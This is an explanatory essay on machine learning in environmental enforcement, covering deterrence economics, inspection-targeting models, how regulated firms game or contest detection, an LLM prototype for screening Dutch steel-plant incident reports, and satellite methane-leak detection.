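# Machine Learning in Environmental Enforcement and How Regulated Firms Respond to It

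## How environmental rules are enforced and where machine learning comes in

Environmental enforcement means making firms, farms and public utilities obey pollution laws. A legislature sets the duties, and an agency turns them into limits for particular sites, checks whether the sites comply and penalises those that do not. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shares this job with the states. For decades, agencies mostly checked compliance by reading polluters' own reports and inspecting sites. Regulators now also have satellite images, instruments that measure continuously, and machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which software learns a task from examples. These tools change how likely a polluter is to get caught, so they bear on the old question of why businesses spend money on controlling pollution.

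### Permits, reports and visits

The US Clean Water Act has a typical design. It prohibits discharging pollutants from a pipe into the nation's waters without a permit, which sets the limits. According to *Clean Water Act* (2021), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, about 335,000 facilities held such permits in fiscal year 2020, but only about 60,000 had to measure their own discharges and report the results. Most of the rest have general permits, which cover a class of similar discharges, such as stormwater runoff from building sites, and usually don't require facilities to report measurements.

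Self-reported data are the numbers that a regulated party (the firm, farm or plant that must obey the rule) supplies about itself, and US water enforcement relies on them heavily. A federal database compares each reported discharge with the permit limit and logs a violation if the figure is too high or the report never arrives. This automated check uses no machine learning, and it can find only what facilities put in their reports. EPA told GAO that about 70 percent of facilities had records complete enough for the agency to track their compliance. Of 17 states whose record-keeping EPA had recently assessed, two met its expectations for accuracy and completeness. An older audit, GAO's *Environmental Enforcement* (1993), raised a worse possibility, that neither EPA nor many of the states could be sure the samples behind the reports were free of error or falsification. Electronic filing, which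 EPA has required since 2015, should help with lost and mistyped reports, but it does little to stop facilities from sampling on days when their pollution is low.

Regulators use inspections to check compliance. Under the Clean Air Act, a full inspection includes reviewing the plant's reports and operating logs, examining its pollution controls, observing the chimney's emissions and, if the other checks are inconclusive, testing the gas in the stack. Inspectors come unannounced. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) puts the typical cost of an inspection at $2,000 to $5,000, and a visit to a small plant usually lasts a day.

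Inspections are few relative to the number of sites. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 8,296 federal inspections in fiscal year 2025, while the agency's public database, *Enforcement and Compliance History Online*, covers more than 1.5 million regulated facilities, or about 180 for each federal inspection. This ratio overstates the gap because states do most of the inspecting. They made 97 percent of the Clean Air Act inspections in Hanna and Oliva's data, which follow some 17,200 manufacturing plants from 1987 to 2001. In any given year, about a third of those plants had an inspection of some kind. But a plant that gets a one-day visit every third year still runs unobserved for about a thousand days between visits.

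The federal effort has not grown either. Benami, Ho and McDonough (2020) report in *Innovations for environmental compliance* that federal inspections fell from nearly 22,000 in 2007 to 12,000 in 2017. The 2017 figure probably includes off-site checks, since EPA lists 8,868 on-site inspections and 11,898 monitoring activities of all kinds for that year. On-site inspections dropped to 3,201 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, and have since recovered to slightly below the 2017 level. Off-site checks rose from 1,208 in 2016 to 5,724 in 2025, partly because the agency changed how it classifies them.

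### From a detection to a fine

A detection is a signal from a sensor or model of a possible violation, and several steps separate it from a penalty. EPA first gathers evidence. According to its *Fact Sheet*, it mostly learns of violations from inspections, required reports and tips from the public. It then notifies the regulated party and tries to settle, and most cases end at this stage. A party that disputes the agency's findings can take the case to a hearing before one of EPA's administrative law judges or to a trial, which can add years.

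Civil liability is strict, so a firm is liable even if it broke the rule by accident or didn't know the rule existed. The government has to show only that the violation more likely than not happened, as EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement* explains. Criminal cases require some level of intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt. Many entries in EPA's public database are never tested against either standard of proof. EPA has cautioned users to treat a "violation" in the records as alleged if no judge or hearing officer has ruled on it.

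EPA concluded 2,127 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, of which 1,107 were penalty orders, 971 were orders to comply and 49 ended in court. Penalties totaled $652 million, 69 percent of it from a single case against the truck maker Hino Motors. *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release* (Sellers, Nost and colleagues, 2026), written for the watchdog group EDGI, examined the administrative cases that EPA both opened and closed in the first year of the second Trump administration. The violator paid no federal penalty in 71 percent of them, compared with 18 percent in the last year of the Biden administration. EPA describes its current approach as "compliance first" and emphasizes returning facilities to compliance quickly. The share of cases that end without a fine matters at least as much as the number of cases when judging the value of detecting a violation.

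### The deterrence model

Economists usually explain compliance with a calculation that Shimshack (2007), in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*, a review written for EPA, traces to Gary Becker's work of 1968. The regulated party weighs the cost of complying against the penalty it can expect. Let C be the cost of complying, p the probability of being caught and F the penalty. The party complies if

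C < p × F

Suppose a small metal-plating shop would have to spend $20,000 to treat its waste water and would be fined $100,000 if caught dumping it untreated. If p, the probability of being fined, is 10 percent, the expected penalty is $10,000 and dumping is cheaper, but if p is 30 percent, the expected penalty is $30,000 and treating is cheaper. The costs are equal when p is 20,000 / 100,000, or 20 percent, so compliance saves the shop money only when p is higher than that. Deterrence, in this sense, is compliance that results from the expected penalty.

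To deter a violation, the fine F must be larger than C / p, the savings from not complying divided by the chance of being caught. An agency that catches one violator in twenty would have to fine the plating shop, which saves $20,000, more than $400,000. EPA designs its penalties to recover what the violator saved by not complying, plus an amount for the seriousness of the violation. Recovering only the $20,000 would leave a violator who was certain to be caught no worse off than a competitor that complied, and a violator with any chance of escaping would come out ahead on average. Any deterrence therefore has to come from the amount added for seriousness.

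The second complication is that "caught" in this formula means both detected and penalised, which matters for every technology that promises better detection. Suppose sensors detect half of all violations and a quarter of those detections end in a penalty. Then p is 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5 percent, and the shop dumps. To raise p above 20 percent, the agency could either detect more than 80 percent of violations or penalise just over 40 percent of those it already detects. Figures from Benami and colleagues suggest that penalising is often the weaker step. Over an eight-year period, between 60 and 75 percent of the Clean Water Act's almost 7,000 major permit holders reported themselves out of compliance. Some of those lapses were probably minor, but the permit holders' own reports revealed them without better sensors.

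The evidence that real firms behave as the model predicts is mixed. In Hanna and Oliva's data, the average fine among plants that paid one was $89,151, while the average plant spent $148,198 on controlling air pollution. Based on fines alone, a typical plant had no financial reason to control its pollution, even if it was sure of being caught. Yet plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent, on average, after an inspection. Part of the reason may be that a fine is seldom the only expense, since EPA can also order a plant to install the equipment it lacked. But Hanna and Oliva found no effect from the likelihood of an inspection alone, although the model predicts that the expected penalty should change behaviour before an inspection happens. Shimshack's review, by contrast, found strong support in the literature for the claim that action against one facility improves behaviour at others,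 though the effect seems to fade.

A field experiment in Norway, described by Benami and colleagues, may help to reconcile the two. Manufacturers there cut their hazardous-waste violations by 15 to 23 percentage points after an audit but did not react to a notice that audits would become more frequent, perhaps because they did not believe it. Deterrence depends on how likely managers think they are to be caught, and some never weigh that risk. Knowledge of the rules also seems to matter, since a survey of Danish livestock farmers in Shimshack's review found compliance 28 percent higher among those who knew the rules well.

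### When the odds change with the hour

So far p has been a single number, but in practice it varies with time and place, and a firm that knows the pattern can dump its waste when or where p is low. Suppose inspectors work office hours, so that p is 30 percent by day and 2 percent at night, and that moving the dirty process to the night shift costs the plating shop $3,000 in extra wages. Treating the waste costs $20,000. Dumping by day costs an expected $30,000. Dumping at night costs an expected $5,000, which is the $3,000 in wages plus 2 percent of the $100,000 fine. The shop moves to the night shift, and the river receives the same waste as before. Hiring more daytime inspectors would not change this. For the shop to comply, C has to be lower than p × F plus the cost of moving at every hour and place open to it, so the average p is a poor guide to whether it will.

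Ships do something similar. Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, studied illegal oil discharges at sea, which Coast Guard aircraft look for with radar. After dark, an observer on the aircraft cannot confirm by eye what the radar has picked up, so the evidence can be challenged in court. Vollaard used the shifting time of sunset over the year to separate evasion from ordinary shipboard routine, and found that discharges moved into the night, when the radar worked just as well but a conviction was less likely. According to the 2015 working version of the paper, discharges had already dropped considerably by then, so the number that moved was fairly small.

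Chinese factories show the same pattern on land. Agarwal, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Disguised Pollution* that sulfur dioxide readings in districts dense with factories rise by 10.8 percent four hours after sunset, and that physical inspections may suppress this only temporarily. Continuous measurement does not necessarily end the practice. Zhao and Yuan found in *Pollution in the Rain* that industrial firms in China timed their pollution even under real-time monitoring.

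In the United States, many air monitors sample particulate pollution only one day in six, which roughly halves the cost of running a site, and EPA publishes the schedule in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days and found that pollution was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was over 7 percent in counties that had recently come close to the legal standard, almost zero in counties where the air had been good, and absent around monitors that ran every day. The evidence also suggested that when a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it used to sample, so polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on those days rather than shifting them to other days. Local governments may have contributed, because the penalties for dirty air fall on whole counties. Cities were 10 percent more likely to issue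 an air-quality warning on monitored days.

Pollution can also move from air to water, as when a plant scrubs a chemical out of its smoke and sends it down the drain. Hanna and Oliva looked for this shift in the years after air inspections and found little or none.

### What the software does

Software does three jobs in enforcement. Each affects p differently, and people can easily credit one with the benefits of another.

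One use of machine learning is detecting events. A program scans satellite images, or the stream of readings from a smokestack or a sewage works, and marks where and when something seems to have happened, such as a jet of gas, a fire, or manure on a field. This can raise the probability of detecting violations at sites that no inspector was going to visit. Benami and colleagues cite work in which image-reading software found 95 percent of the large livestock operations it was looking for, with a tenth of the resources of a comparable manual search.

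Machine learning can also rank facilities by predicted risk, so that inspectors know where to go first. The idea is older than machine learning. By the time of Hanna and Oliva's study, EPA already had a computer model that ranked plants for air inspections by their emissions, compliance record and local air quality. A better ranking adds no inspections, so it raises p for facilities at the top of the list and lowers it for those at the bottom. This is a good trade as long as the facilities at the bottom really are clean and do not find out their rank.

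The remaining job is screening text. Agencies receive more complaints, tips and incident reports than their staff can read promptly, and software can sort them by urgency or subject. Benami and colleagues note that agencies outside environmental regulation have used machine learning for this. Screening raises p only where someone has already made a written report, and its mistakes are hard to notice because nothing alerts staff when a complaint is wrongly ranked low.

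Much of the software in all three jobs is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as "violation" and "no violation". To make one, people first label a large set of examples. For instance, they might mark which of several thousand satellite pictures of fields show freshly spread manure. The program gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, at first more or less at random. It compares the score with the human label, adjusts its internal settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole set many times. The developers then test it on labelled pictures they had kept back, because a program can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

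The program gives each field a score, and someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which a field is flagged for action. For example, suppose six fields score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.05, and the first, second and fourth have manure on them. With a threshold of 0.7, the program correctly flags two fields and misses one. With a threshold of 0.3, it flags all three fields with manure, but also a clean one, which is a false positive (a detection where there was no violation). Calculation alone can't settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how much harm a missed violation or a wrong accusation does, and who bears it. Often an agency sets the threshold according to its budget, so one with staff for 500 visits takes the 500 highest scores. Where violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can produce more false positives than correct detections.

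An engineer can also set a threshold without machine learning by deciding that a reading above some value counts as a detection, as the federal water database does with permit limits. Such a rule is cruder, but anyone can see why it flagged a reading. A classifier depends on its labels, and inspectors visit some plants far more than others (dirtier ones, in Hanna and Oliva's data), so a model trained on inspection records has the least data about the places nobody has checked. Some of those records are also only alleged violations that EPA warned about.

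### Complying, gaming and contesting

A regulated party that knows a detector is monitoring it can respond in three broad ways. It can comply by reducing the harm that the rule exists to prevent. It can game the detector by changing what the detector picks up without reducing that harm. Or it can contest the detection by arguing that the event never happened, came from someone else's site or broke no rule.

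A detector can't distinguish complying from gaming, because the alarms stop in both cases. Telling them apart takes a second measurement that the regulated party did not anticipate. Zou needed satellite data because the ground monitors were themselves suspect. Hino Motors is a clear example of gaming. The company admitted to falsifying emissions data and concealing software functions that affected emission controls between 2010 and 2019, and more than 105,000 engines that did not meet the standards reached American trucks. Zou's monitored days are a mixed case, since the air really was cleaner then, but regulators treat the sampled day as representative of the five days around it. A firm can also game a targeting model by altering the records used to calculate its score, and computer scientists have a formal theory of this.

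Contesting a finding is not necessarily evasion. A farmer whose clean field got a high score should object, and the objection may be the only way the agency learns that its classifier was wrong. But polluters can use the same right and plan for it in advance. Ship captains who waited until dark to discharge oil were gaming the surveillance flights so that they would have a better case if they contested a charge.

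## Models that choose which facilities US regulators inspect

In 2018 Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, then graduate students at Stanford University, estimated how much a targeting model, which ranks facilities by predicted risk, could add to inspections under the Clean Water Act. Each year, federal and state agencies inspected less than a tenth of the facilities they regulated, according to Stanford News' *Stanford students deploy machine learning to aid environmental monitoring* (2018). The students trained their models on past inspection records to predict whether a facility would fail an inspection, using facts such as its location, industry and inspection history. They then used the models to give every facility a risk score, including those no inspector had visited.

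Next the students compared four plans for allocating inspections by score. Under the plan with the fewest constraints, inspectors could expect to find over seven times as many violations as under existing practice. No agency could follow that plan, because each state has its own budget and a facility with no chance of being inspected has little reason to comply. When the students gave every facility a minimum chance of inspection and kept inspections within each state's budget, inspectors could expect to find about twice as many violations as under existing practice.

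A hypothetical example shows why the constraints so sharply reduce the number of violations inspectors find. Suppose there are 1,000 facilities and money for 100 inspections. An inspector has a 60 percent chance of finding a violation at 100 of the facilities and a 5 percent chance at the other 900. Inspectors who picked at random would expect to find 10 or 11 violations, and inspectors who went only to the risky 100 would expect 60. If they spent half their visits on the risky group and half on a random draw from the rest, they would expect about 32. State budgets can reduce the total even more. If all the risky facilities were in one state that could pay for only 20 of the 100 visits, the expected total would drop to 16, because the other 80 visits would go to facilities with a 5 percent chance of a violation.

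Doubling the number of violations found would still be a big gain for an agency with a flat budget. But the students calculated that increase from the scores, and nobody sent inspectors to the top of the list to check it. Most facilities on the list had no recent inspection to compare with their scores.

### A trial against EPA's own choices

EPA did test a different model in the field. It covers large quantity generators, the facilities that produce the most hazardous waste, which EPA regulates under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA). Fellows in the Data Science for Social Good programme built an early version as a summer project. They projected that better targeting would raise the pollution prevented from 340,000 to 960,000 tons a year. The University of Chicago's Energy & Environment Lab, which began working with EPA in 2015, developed the model further.

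*Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting* (Greenstone 2018), a set of slides by the lab's faculty director, explains the method. The researchers collected 15 years of data on each facility's location, industry and record under hazardous-waste and other environmental laws. They illustrate the model with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about whether anyone inspected the facility in the last year, whether it violated the rules in the last five years, and whether it shipped more than five tons of waste. The answers lead to a label, "violator" or "non-violator". Software chooses the questions that best separate past violators from other facilities. A random forest consists of many such trees, each grown from a different random part of the data, and a facility's score reflects how many of them label it a "violator".

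To test the model, the researchers trained it on data from 2000 to 2013, predicted 2014, and compared the predictions with what inspectors found that year. The model's picks had severe violations about 50 percent more often than EPA's. But this comparison can only use facilities that someone inspected, which are about 2 percent of sites according to *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the lab's later working paper on the project. Inspectors don't choose sites at random. They might visit a plant because a neighbour complained or because they saw drums stacked behind the fence. A model with no record of the complaint learns only that plants of this size and industry tend to violate, and may predict the same for similar plants that nobody has complained about.

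EPA staff weren't convinced by the model's results on old data, according to UChicago E&E Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning*, so the researchers proposed a trial comparing the model's picks with the staff's. Staff chose half of the facilities to inspect and the model's ranking supplied the other half (Meckel 2019, *Are Inspections Going to Waste?*). The trial ran in EPA's regional offices from fiscal year 2017 to 2019. By October 2018, inspectors had found severe violations at 22 percent of the facilities staff chose and 40 percent of those the model chose. That is an 82 percent increase, the same figure the lab reports, though the working paper gives 79 percent. The gain expected from the old data was 46 percent, according to the working paper, so the model did better in the trial than predicted. The researchers had worried that selection bias would make it do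 worse.

Inspectors still found no severe violation at six in ten of the facilities the model picked, a precision of 40 percent. Greenstone calculated that EPA, which made about 1,190 hazardous-waste inspections in fiscal year 2017, could have found 214 more severe violators with the same effort, or the same number with 535 fewer inspections. These figures assume that the 40 percent rate would hold for a list of that length. Inspectors in the trial visited the model's top picks, and the hit rate normally falls further down a ranking. The trial also counted violations and did not test the projected tons of pollution.

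EPA adopted the model with better evidence than most enforcement tools have. EPA (2023) describes the trial as its enforcement programme's first rigorous field experiment with a predictive targeting model. The agency gave the scores to its regions and the states for planning their 2021 inspections, and said it would give them new scores each year through its enforcement database. UChicago E&E Lab reports that EPA then set up a National Targeting Center to offer such models to regional and state regulators. The lab says it is building other models for air and water, with satellite data among the inputs.

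The model seems to be in use today, though it is hard to tell how much it affects inspections. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) found 82 entries in the agency's 2025 list of AI uses, and the hazardous-waste model was the only one that EPA had both deployed and classed as "high-impact". The agency's AI strategy (EPA, 2025) still described enforcement targeting as "a proof-of-concept model", but it cites the August 2024 version of the list, EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, which has been updated several times since. Regulators are free to combine the scores with their own judgment, so "deployed" could mean anything from inspectors following the model's list to barely using its scores.

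A minimum inspection rate also limits the model's effect. EPA expects regulators to inspect 20 percent of the large generators in each state every year, according to EPA Office of Inspector General (2026), which would cover each one once in five years. From 2020 to 2024 inspectors reached 5,499 of 6,827, or 81 percent, according to *Evaluation of Trends in Resource Conservation and Recovery Act State-Level Enforcement Data*, a summary of the audit by the law firm Mitchell Williams. Where a state meets the minimum, a ranking can affect which plants get an early or second visit, but it can't permanently exempt a plant that looks clean.

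The same audit suggests that better targeting may do little to raise a violator's risk of a penalty. Inspectors made 8,800 visits and found at least one violation on 4,661 of them. Agencies took 5,156 enforcement actions, mostly informal ones such as letters, and 535 included a penalty. If each penalty came from a different visit, about one in nine visits that found a violation led to a penalty. A generator that breaks the rules and is inspected every five years therefore has a little over a 2 percent chance of a penalty each year (20 percent times one in nine). If the model doubled its chance of a visit, that would rise to between 4 and 5 percent. Many of these violations may have been too small to deserve a fine, but for the rest, enforcement is weakest at the penalty stage.

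### The bottom of the list

Ranking facilities for inspection can remove the incentive for low-ranked ones to comply. Suppose metal-plating shops comply only when their chance of being caught is above 20 percent. If an agency inspects a random quarter of the shops each year and fines every one it finds dumping, all of them comply. If it instead inspects the quarter with the highest scores, the other three-quarters can dump without risking a fine, provided they know where they rank.

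EPA planned to share the hazardous-waste scores through the version of its database that only regulators see, but firms could still estimate their chances of inspection. The Stanford students built their model from data that anyone can download, and a consultant could do the same for a client. Most managers would hardly need a model, since they could guess that a plant with a clean record and no inspections for years is unlikely to be inspected.

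EPA studied underground fuel tanks in Louisiana and Arkansas after Congress required an inspection at least every three years. More frequent inspections improved compliance in both states, and the effect was larger at facilities that had passed their last inspection than at those that had failed it. A model that looks for the facilities most likely to be in violation would tend to give a low rank to those that had passed, so it may take visits away from the places where inspections were doing the most to prevent violations.

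According to Stanford News, the Stanford students warned that regulated parties might manipulate the data they report to avoid penalties, and might relax their standards if they knew the algorithm was unlikely to pick them. The students proposed choosing some facilities at random regardless of their scores, retraining the model periodically on new data, and carefully assessing whether to include self-reported data.

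Retraining the model does little without random visits. If inspectors go only to facilities with high scores, they collect new data only from those facilities, and a low-ranked shop that has started dumping still looks clean in every later version of the model. A few random visits can supply the missing records, but deterring low-ranked shops takes many more, because a 5 percent chance of a visit is far below the 20 percent that would make the plating shop treat its waste.

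### Scores that follow the owner

Texas uses a cheaper method than machine learning to make firms worry about inspections. The state's regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, uses a fixed formula to score each site on its own compliance history and each owner on the history of all its sites. A high score means a bad record and brings more inspections, so a violation at one gas station can send inspectors to the owner's other stations.

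Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026), in *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, studied 7,379 Texas plants that came under the hazardous-waste or clean-water rules between 2012 and 2020. The average plant had about three sister plants, and a few owners had more than 40. Violations at one plant were correlated with violations at its owner's other plants, and a given plant had fewer violations when its chance of inspection was higher.

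Leisten and Vreugdenhil then built a mathematical model of how owners weigh the cost of cleaning up against the risk of being caught, fitted it to the data, and simulated a budget increase that raised the chance of inspecting each plant by 10 percentage points on average. Among owners with several plants, spending the extra money according to plant scores cut the social cost of pollution by 55.3 percent compared with spending it regardless of scores, and spending it according to owner scores cut that cost by 76.2 percent. The social cost is partly a guess about the regulator's priorities, because the researchers infer it from how Texas divides its inspections among industries, but more direct measures of pollution gave similar results.

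Linking might work for two reasons. A violation at one plant could help the regulator decide where else to look, which accounts for 8.7 of the 76.2 points. The remaining 67.5 points come from deterrence, because an owner who lets one plant break the rules now risks scrutiny at the others. Suppose the plating shop has three sister shops and a 10 percent chance of being caught dumping. Its expected fine of $10,000 is less than the $20,000 it would spend on treating the waste, so it dumps. If being caught also brought scrutiny that cost the owner $40,000 at each sister shop, the expected loss would rise by 10 percent of $120,000, to $22,000, and treating the waste would be cheaper.

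Most of the benefit in Texas thus comes from owners who change their behaviour because they know the consequences of a bad score. The Chicago trial couldn't detect this effect because it compared two lists of facilities to visit. A random forest with thousands of inputs probably wouldn't produce the effect anyway, since the owner of a gas station can't respond to a score without knowing what raises it. The Texas formula ignores an owner's plants in other states, which Leisten and Vreugdenhil suggest adding, and owners might try to keep a bad plant off their record by registering it under another company.

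### Whose pollution counts

The choice of which facilities a model covers and what it predicts can move inspections from one town to another. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, examined an EPA initiative to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act by 2022. Significant noncompliance is EPA's label for the most serious violations, and about 30 percent of facilities had it in fiscal year 2018. EPA was working with academic labs on models to support the initiative, and Benami and colleagues built prototypes to see where such models would direct attention.

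The initiative covered about 28,000 facilities with individual permits, each written for a single site. It left out nearly 38,000 with general permits because states did not yet have to send those facilities' reports to EPA. Which kind of permit a sewage plant has depends largely on its state, and neighbours such as Virginia and North Carolina have made different choices. Nationally, 42 percent of sewage treatment plants had general permits and were excluded, though their discharge limits were much like those of the included plants. Minority residents made up an average of 24 percent of the population around general permit holders and about 19 percent around individual permit holders, so the exclusion shifted attention toward whiter areas before any model ran. The rate of significant noncompliance was almost the same in both groups, although there was some reason to treat them differently,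 since more than half of general permits are for stormwater, where heavy rain can cause a violation.

The next choice was what to predict. A facility falls into significant noncompliance for its discharges if it exceeds a limit by any amount four times within two quarters, or twice by a wide margin, which is 40 percent for ordinary pollutants like nitrogen and 20 percent for toxic ones. Benami and colleagues trained a classifier, again a random forest, to predict whether a facility would be in this state in the last quarter of 2019. They then trained a second forest on the same 27 inputs to predict how far over its limits each facility would go. For this they added up the excesses, each divided by its own threshold:

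E = Σ (ordinary excess, in percent) / 40 + Σ (toxic excess, in percent) / 20

A plant that was 80 percent over its nitrogen limit and 40 percent over its copper limit would score 2 + 2 = 4, and one that was 800 percent over for nitrogen alone would score 20. The classifier labels both as violators, and fixing either improves the national rate by the same amount. Of the 1,590 individual permit holders in significant noncompliance that reported nitrogen, the half with the smallest excesses accounted for 1.8 percent of the total excess, measured in percent over the limit, while one facility accounted for 40 percent. EPA could have reached its goal for nitrogen by bringing the half with the smallest excesses into compliance, which would have left over 98 percent of the total excess in place.

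When each forest picked the same number of facilities, only about half the facilities on one list were also on the other. The facilities picked by the forest that predicted amounts were, on average, nearly twice as far over their limits as the classifier's picks, but 87 percent of them were in significant noncompliance, compared with 97 percent of the classifier's. The classifier favoured small facilities in rural areas. Population density averaged about 400 people per square mile around its picks and nearly 700 around the picks by amount. The average share of minority residents nearby differed less, at 16.7 percent for the classifier and 19 percent for the picks by amount, and median income was almost the same. Neither list measures harm, since the percentage over a limit doesn't account for how many people drink from the river.

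A firm can also easily aim to stay just under a target's threshold. Under the definition above, a plant can go 39 percent over its nitrogen limit three times in two quarters and stay out of significant noncompliance. A plant at ten times its limit would remain in significant noncompliance even if it cut its pollution in half.

The prototype classifier had an AUC of 0.93, meaning that a randomly chosen violator got a higher score than a randomly chosen complier 93 percent of the time. But the "violators" here are facilities whose own reports put them over the limit, whereas the Stanford model predicted what an inspector would find. A plant that doctors its samples therefore lowers its score and is also recorded as compliant, which makes the low score look correct. A plant that sends no reports drops out of the data altogether. Missing reports were the most common reason for significant noncompliance,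 accounting for nearly three-quarters of the cases in 2018.

### Language models that read incident reports

Targeting models work from tables of records, but much of what reaches a regulator is text. According to National Law Review, EPA plans to use AI to find breaches of lead paint rules in renovation paperwork and leases, and to draft enforcement actions, with officials making the final decision. Researchers in the Netherlands built and tested a similar prototype, which screens the industrial accidents a factory reports against the text of its permit (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026, *Automated Call for Action*).

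The case study is Tata Steel's site at IJmuiden, on the Dutch coast, where two coke plants have been under enhanced supervision since June 2023. The plants reported 707 incidents, such as leaks, to the regional environmental service in 2025. For each one, the program uses wind data to estimate where the release drifted, compares readings from air monitors along that path with those from the previous 30 days, and counts complaints from the neighbourhoods underneath. It summarises the results in a paragraph and retrieves the permit conditions that seem most relevant. A large language model, software that generates text, then writes a report citing those conditions. At the end of the month, the model uses all the reports to recommend for or against a formal investigation, or answers "inconclusive".

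Jurkevicius and Hsu tested the prototype on the 74 incidents of March 2025. With a standard search method, 58.1 percent of the reports cited a condition that applied only to the other coke plant, which would be embarrassing if the company contested the case. When they labelled each condition by plant and moved the wrong plant's conditions to the bottom of the list, the figure dropped to zero. The prototype may still pick the wrong condition for the right plant. No public record shows which incidents the inspectors thought worth pursuing, so the recommendations could not be compared with the inspectors' judgments. Another language model graded the reports.

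They also removed one kind of evidence at a time. With all the evidence included, the recommendation for the month was "inconclusive". Without the air measurements, it changed to "yes" in two of three runs, so the program was more likely to recommend an investigation when it had less evidence. Removing the residents' complaints made no measurable difference. The air data are also limited. Only two of the six monitors measure gases, none measures benzene or heavy metals, and the permit limits what leaves the chimney, which a monitor a few kilometres away cannot measure.

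*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a wider range of enforcement work. The benchmark, published in July, has 2,521 test items in 14 tasks, drawn from real case files including complaints, inspection records, interview transcripts and penalty decisions. Each item comes with a model answer and a scoring guide, and a language model marks the open-ended tasks. The five strongest systems scored between 82.8 and 89.4 out of 100 at naming the right type of penalty, but between 22.5 and 29.1 at spotting contradictions in the evidence. Combining several pieces of evidence was almost as hard, with a top score of 49.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model overall, scored 23.6 on this task, although it got 97.3 for extracting facts from documents.

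Models released since July may do better, but among those tested, greater size did not ensure better results. Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, came within about five points of GPT-5.5 overall, which is encouraging for a local agency that wants to run its own model. Having the models reason at length before answering improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

A firm that writes its own incident reports could exploit these weaknesses. When several incidents happen within three hours of each other, the Dutch prototype cannot determine which one caused a high reading, so it divides the severity among them. A factory that filed one bad release as four incidents would cut the severity of each to a quarter. The program uses the wind from the hour given in the notification, so a false time could place the calculated plume over the sea, where there are no monitors. A plant that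 pollutes heavily all month also raises the 30-day average, which makes its worst days look more ordinary. There is no evidence that Tata Steel has done any of this, and the experiments used the company's notifications as filed.

To catch a false notification, a reader has to notice that it conflicts with something else in the file, such as a resident's complaint about the smell two hours before the reported start of the leak. The five leading models in WuYu-EnvLE-Bench all scored below 30 points on spotting contradictions, and residents' complaints did not change the result in the Dutch prototype.

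## How satellites and software find methane leaks

Inspectors watching Tata Steel's coke plants depend on the company to report incidents. A satellite can find unreported releases, using data collected independently of the regulated firm. Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, suits this search because it leaks invisibly from wells, pipelines, coal mines and landfills, and a few sites leak far more than the rest. Duren, Cusworth and colleagues (2025) report in *The Carbon Mapper emissions monitoring system* that aircraft surveys of California traced over a third of the state's methane inventory to less than 0.2 percent of its infrastructure. Carbon Mapper, a non-profit, publishes methane detections, mainly from Tanager-1, a satellite that Planet Labs launched in August 2024.

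### From sunlight to a plume

A methane satellite measures sunlight that has passed through the air and reflected off the ground. Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths, and Carbon Mapper uses a strong band between 2,200 and 2,400 nanometres, roughly three times the wavelength of red light. A spectrometer splits the light from each pixel, the smallest patch of ground the instrument can distinguish, into narrow bands of wavelength, and Tanager-1 records more than 400 of them. Extra methane above a pixel darkens the bands that methane absorbs.

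Software then searches for that pattern. The standard method, a matched filter, calculates the scene's ordinary spectrum from the other pixels in the image. It then scores each pixel by how far its spectrum departs from the ordinary one in the way methane would cause. The score is in parts per million times metres, so 1,000 could mean an extra 10 parts per million of methane through 100 metres of air. The filter is a fixed formula and involves no machine learning.

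Roads, solar panels, mountain ranges and dunes can raise the score because they absorb light much as methane does. Instrument noise can raise it too. In *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2025) flagged every cluster of pixels that scored above 500 in 200 images from EMIT, a NASA spectrometer on the International Space Station. This rule found 225 of the 311 plumes of released gas that analysts had marked, but it also raised 79,273 false alarms.

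Carbon Mapper relies on analysts to identify methane plumes, and software then traces their outlines. The analysts check every image for cloud, smoke and instrument faults before looking for plumes. They publish a plume only if they can connect it to a credible source on the ground, because methane can drift some distance from where it was released.

### Neural networks that look for plumes

The United Nations Environment Programme has automated more of the search in its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which notifies governments and companies of large leaks. MARS analysts use a neural network, a type of machine-learning program, to pick out possible leaks. The network receives an ordinary colour picture and the matched-filter map, and estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a plume. Růžička and colleagues trained and tested it on 3,806 leaks that analysts had outlined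 in EMIT images and 5,965 places that the analysts had confirmed were clear.

Networks that start training from different random settings tend to make different mistakes, so the team trained five and averaged their outputs. On the same 200 images, false alarms fell from an average of 3,565 for a single network to 1,501 for the five combined. Together, the five networks found 207 of the 311 plumes.

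On full images, the network's precision, the share of its detections that were correct, was about 12 percent. On small test tiles, many of them centred on known leaks, about 80 percent of the pixels it marked as methane were correct. Full images contain cities, rivers and mountains that were rare in its training data, and almost none of that ground has a leak. Testing a detector only on sites with leaks greatly underestimates how many false alarms it will produce in use.

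Such low precision would be unacceptable if the network sent the alerts itself, but in MARS an analyst confirms the real plumes and deletes the rest with one click. During the first eleven months, the network processed 25,024 images from three satellite instruments, analysts verified 2,851 leaks, and the UN sent 834 notifications. Undetected plumes are harder to deal with, because analysts are less likely to notice a leak the network misses at a site they don't already watch.

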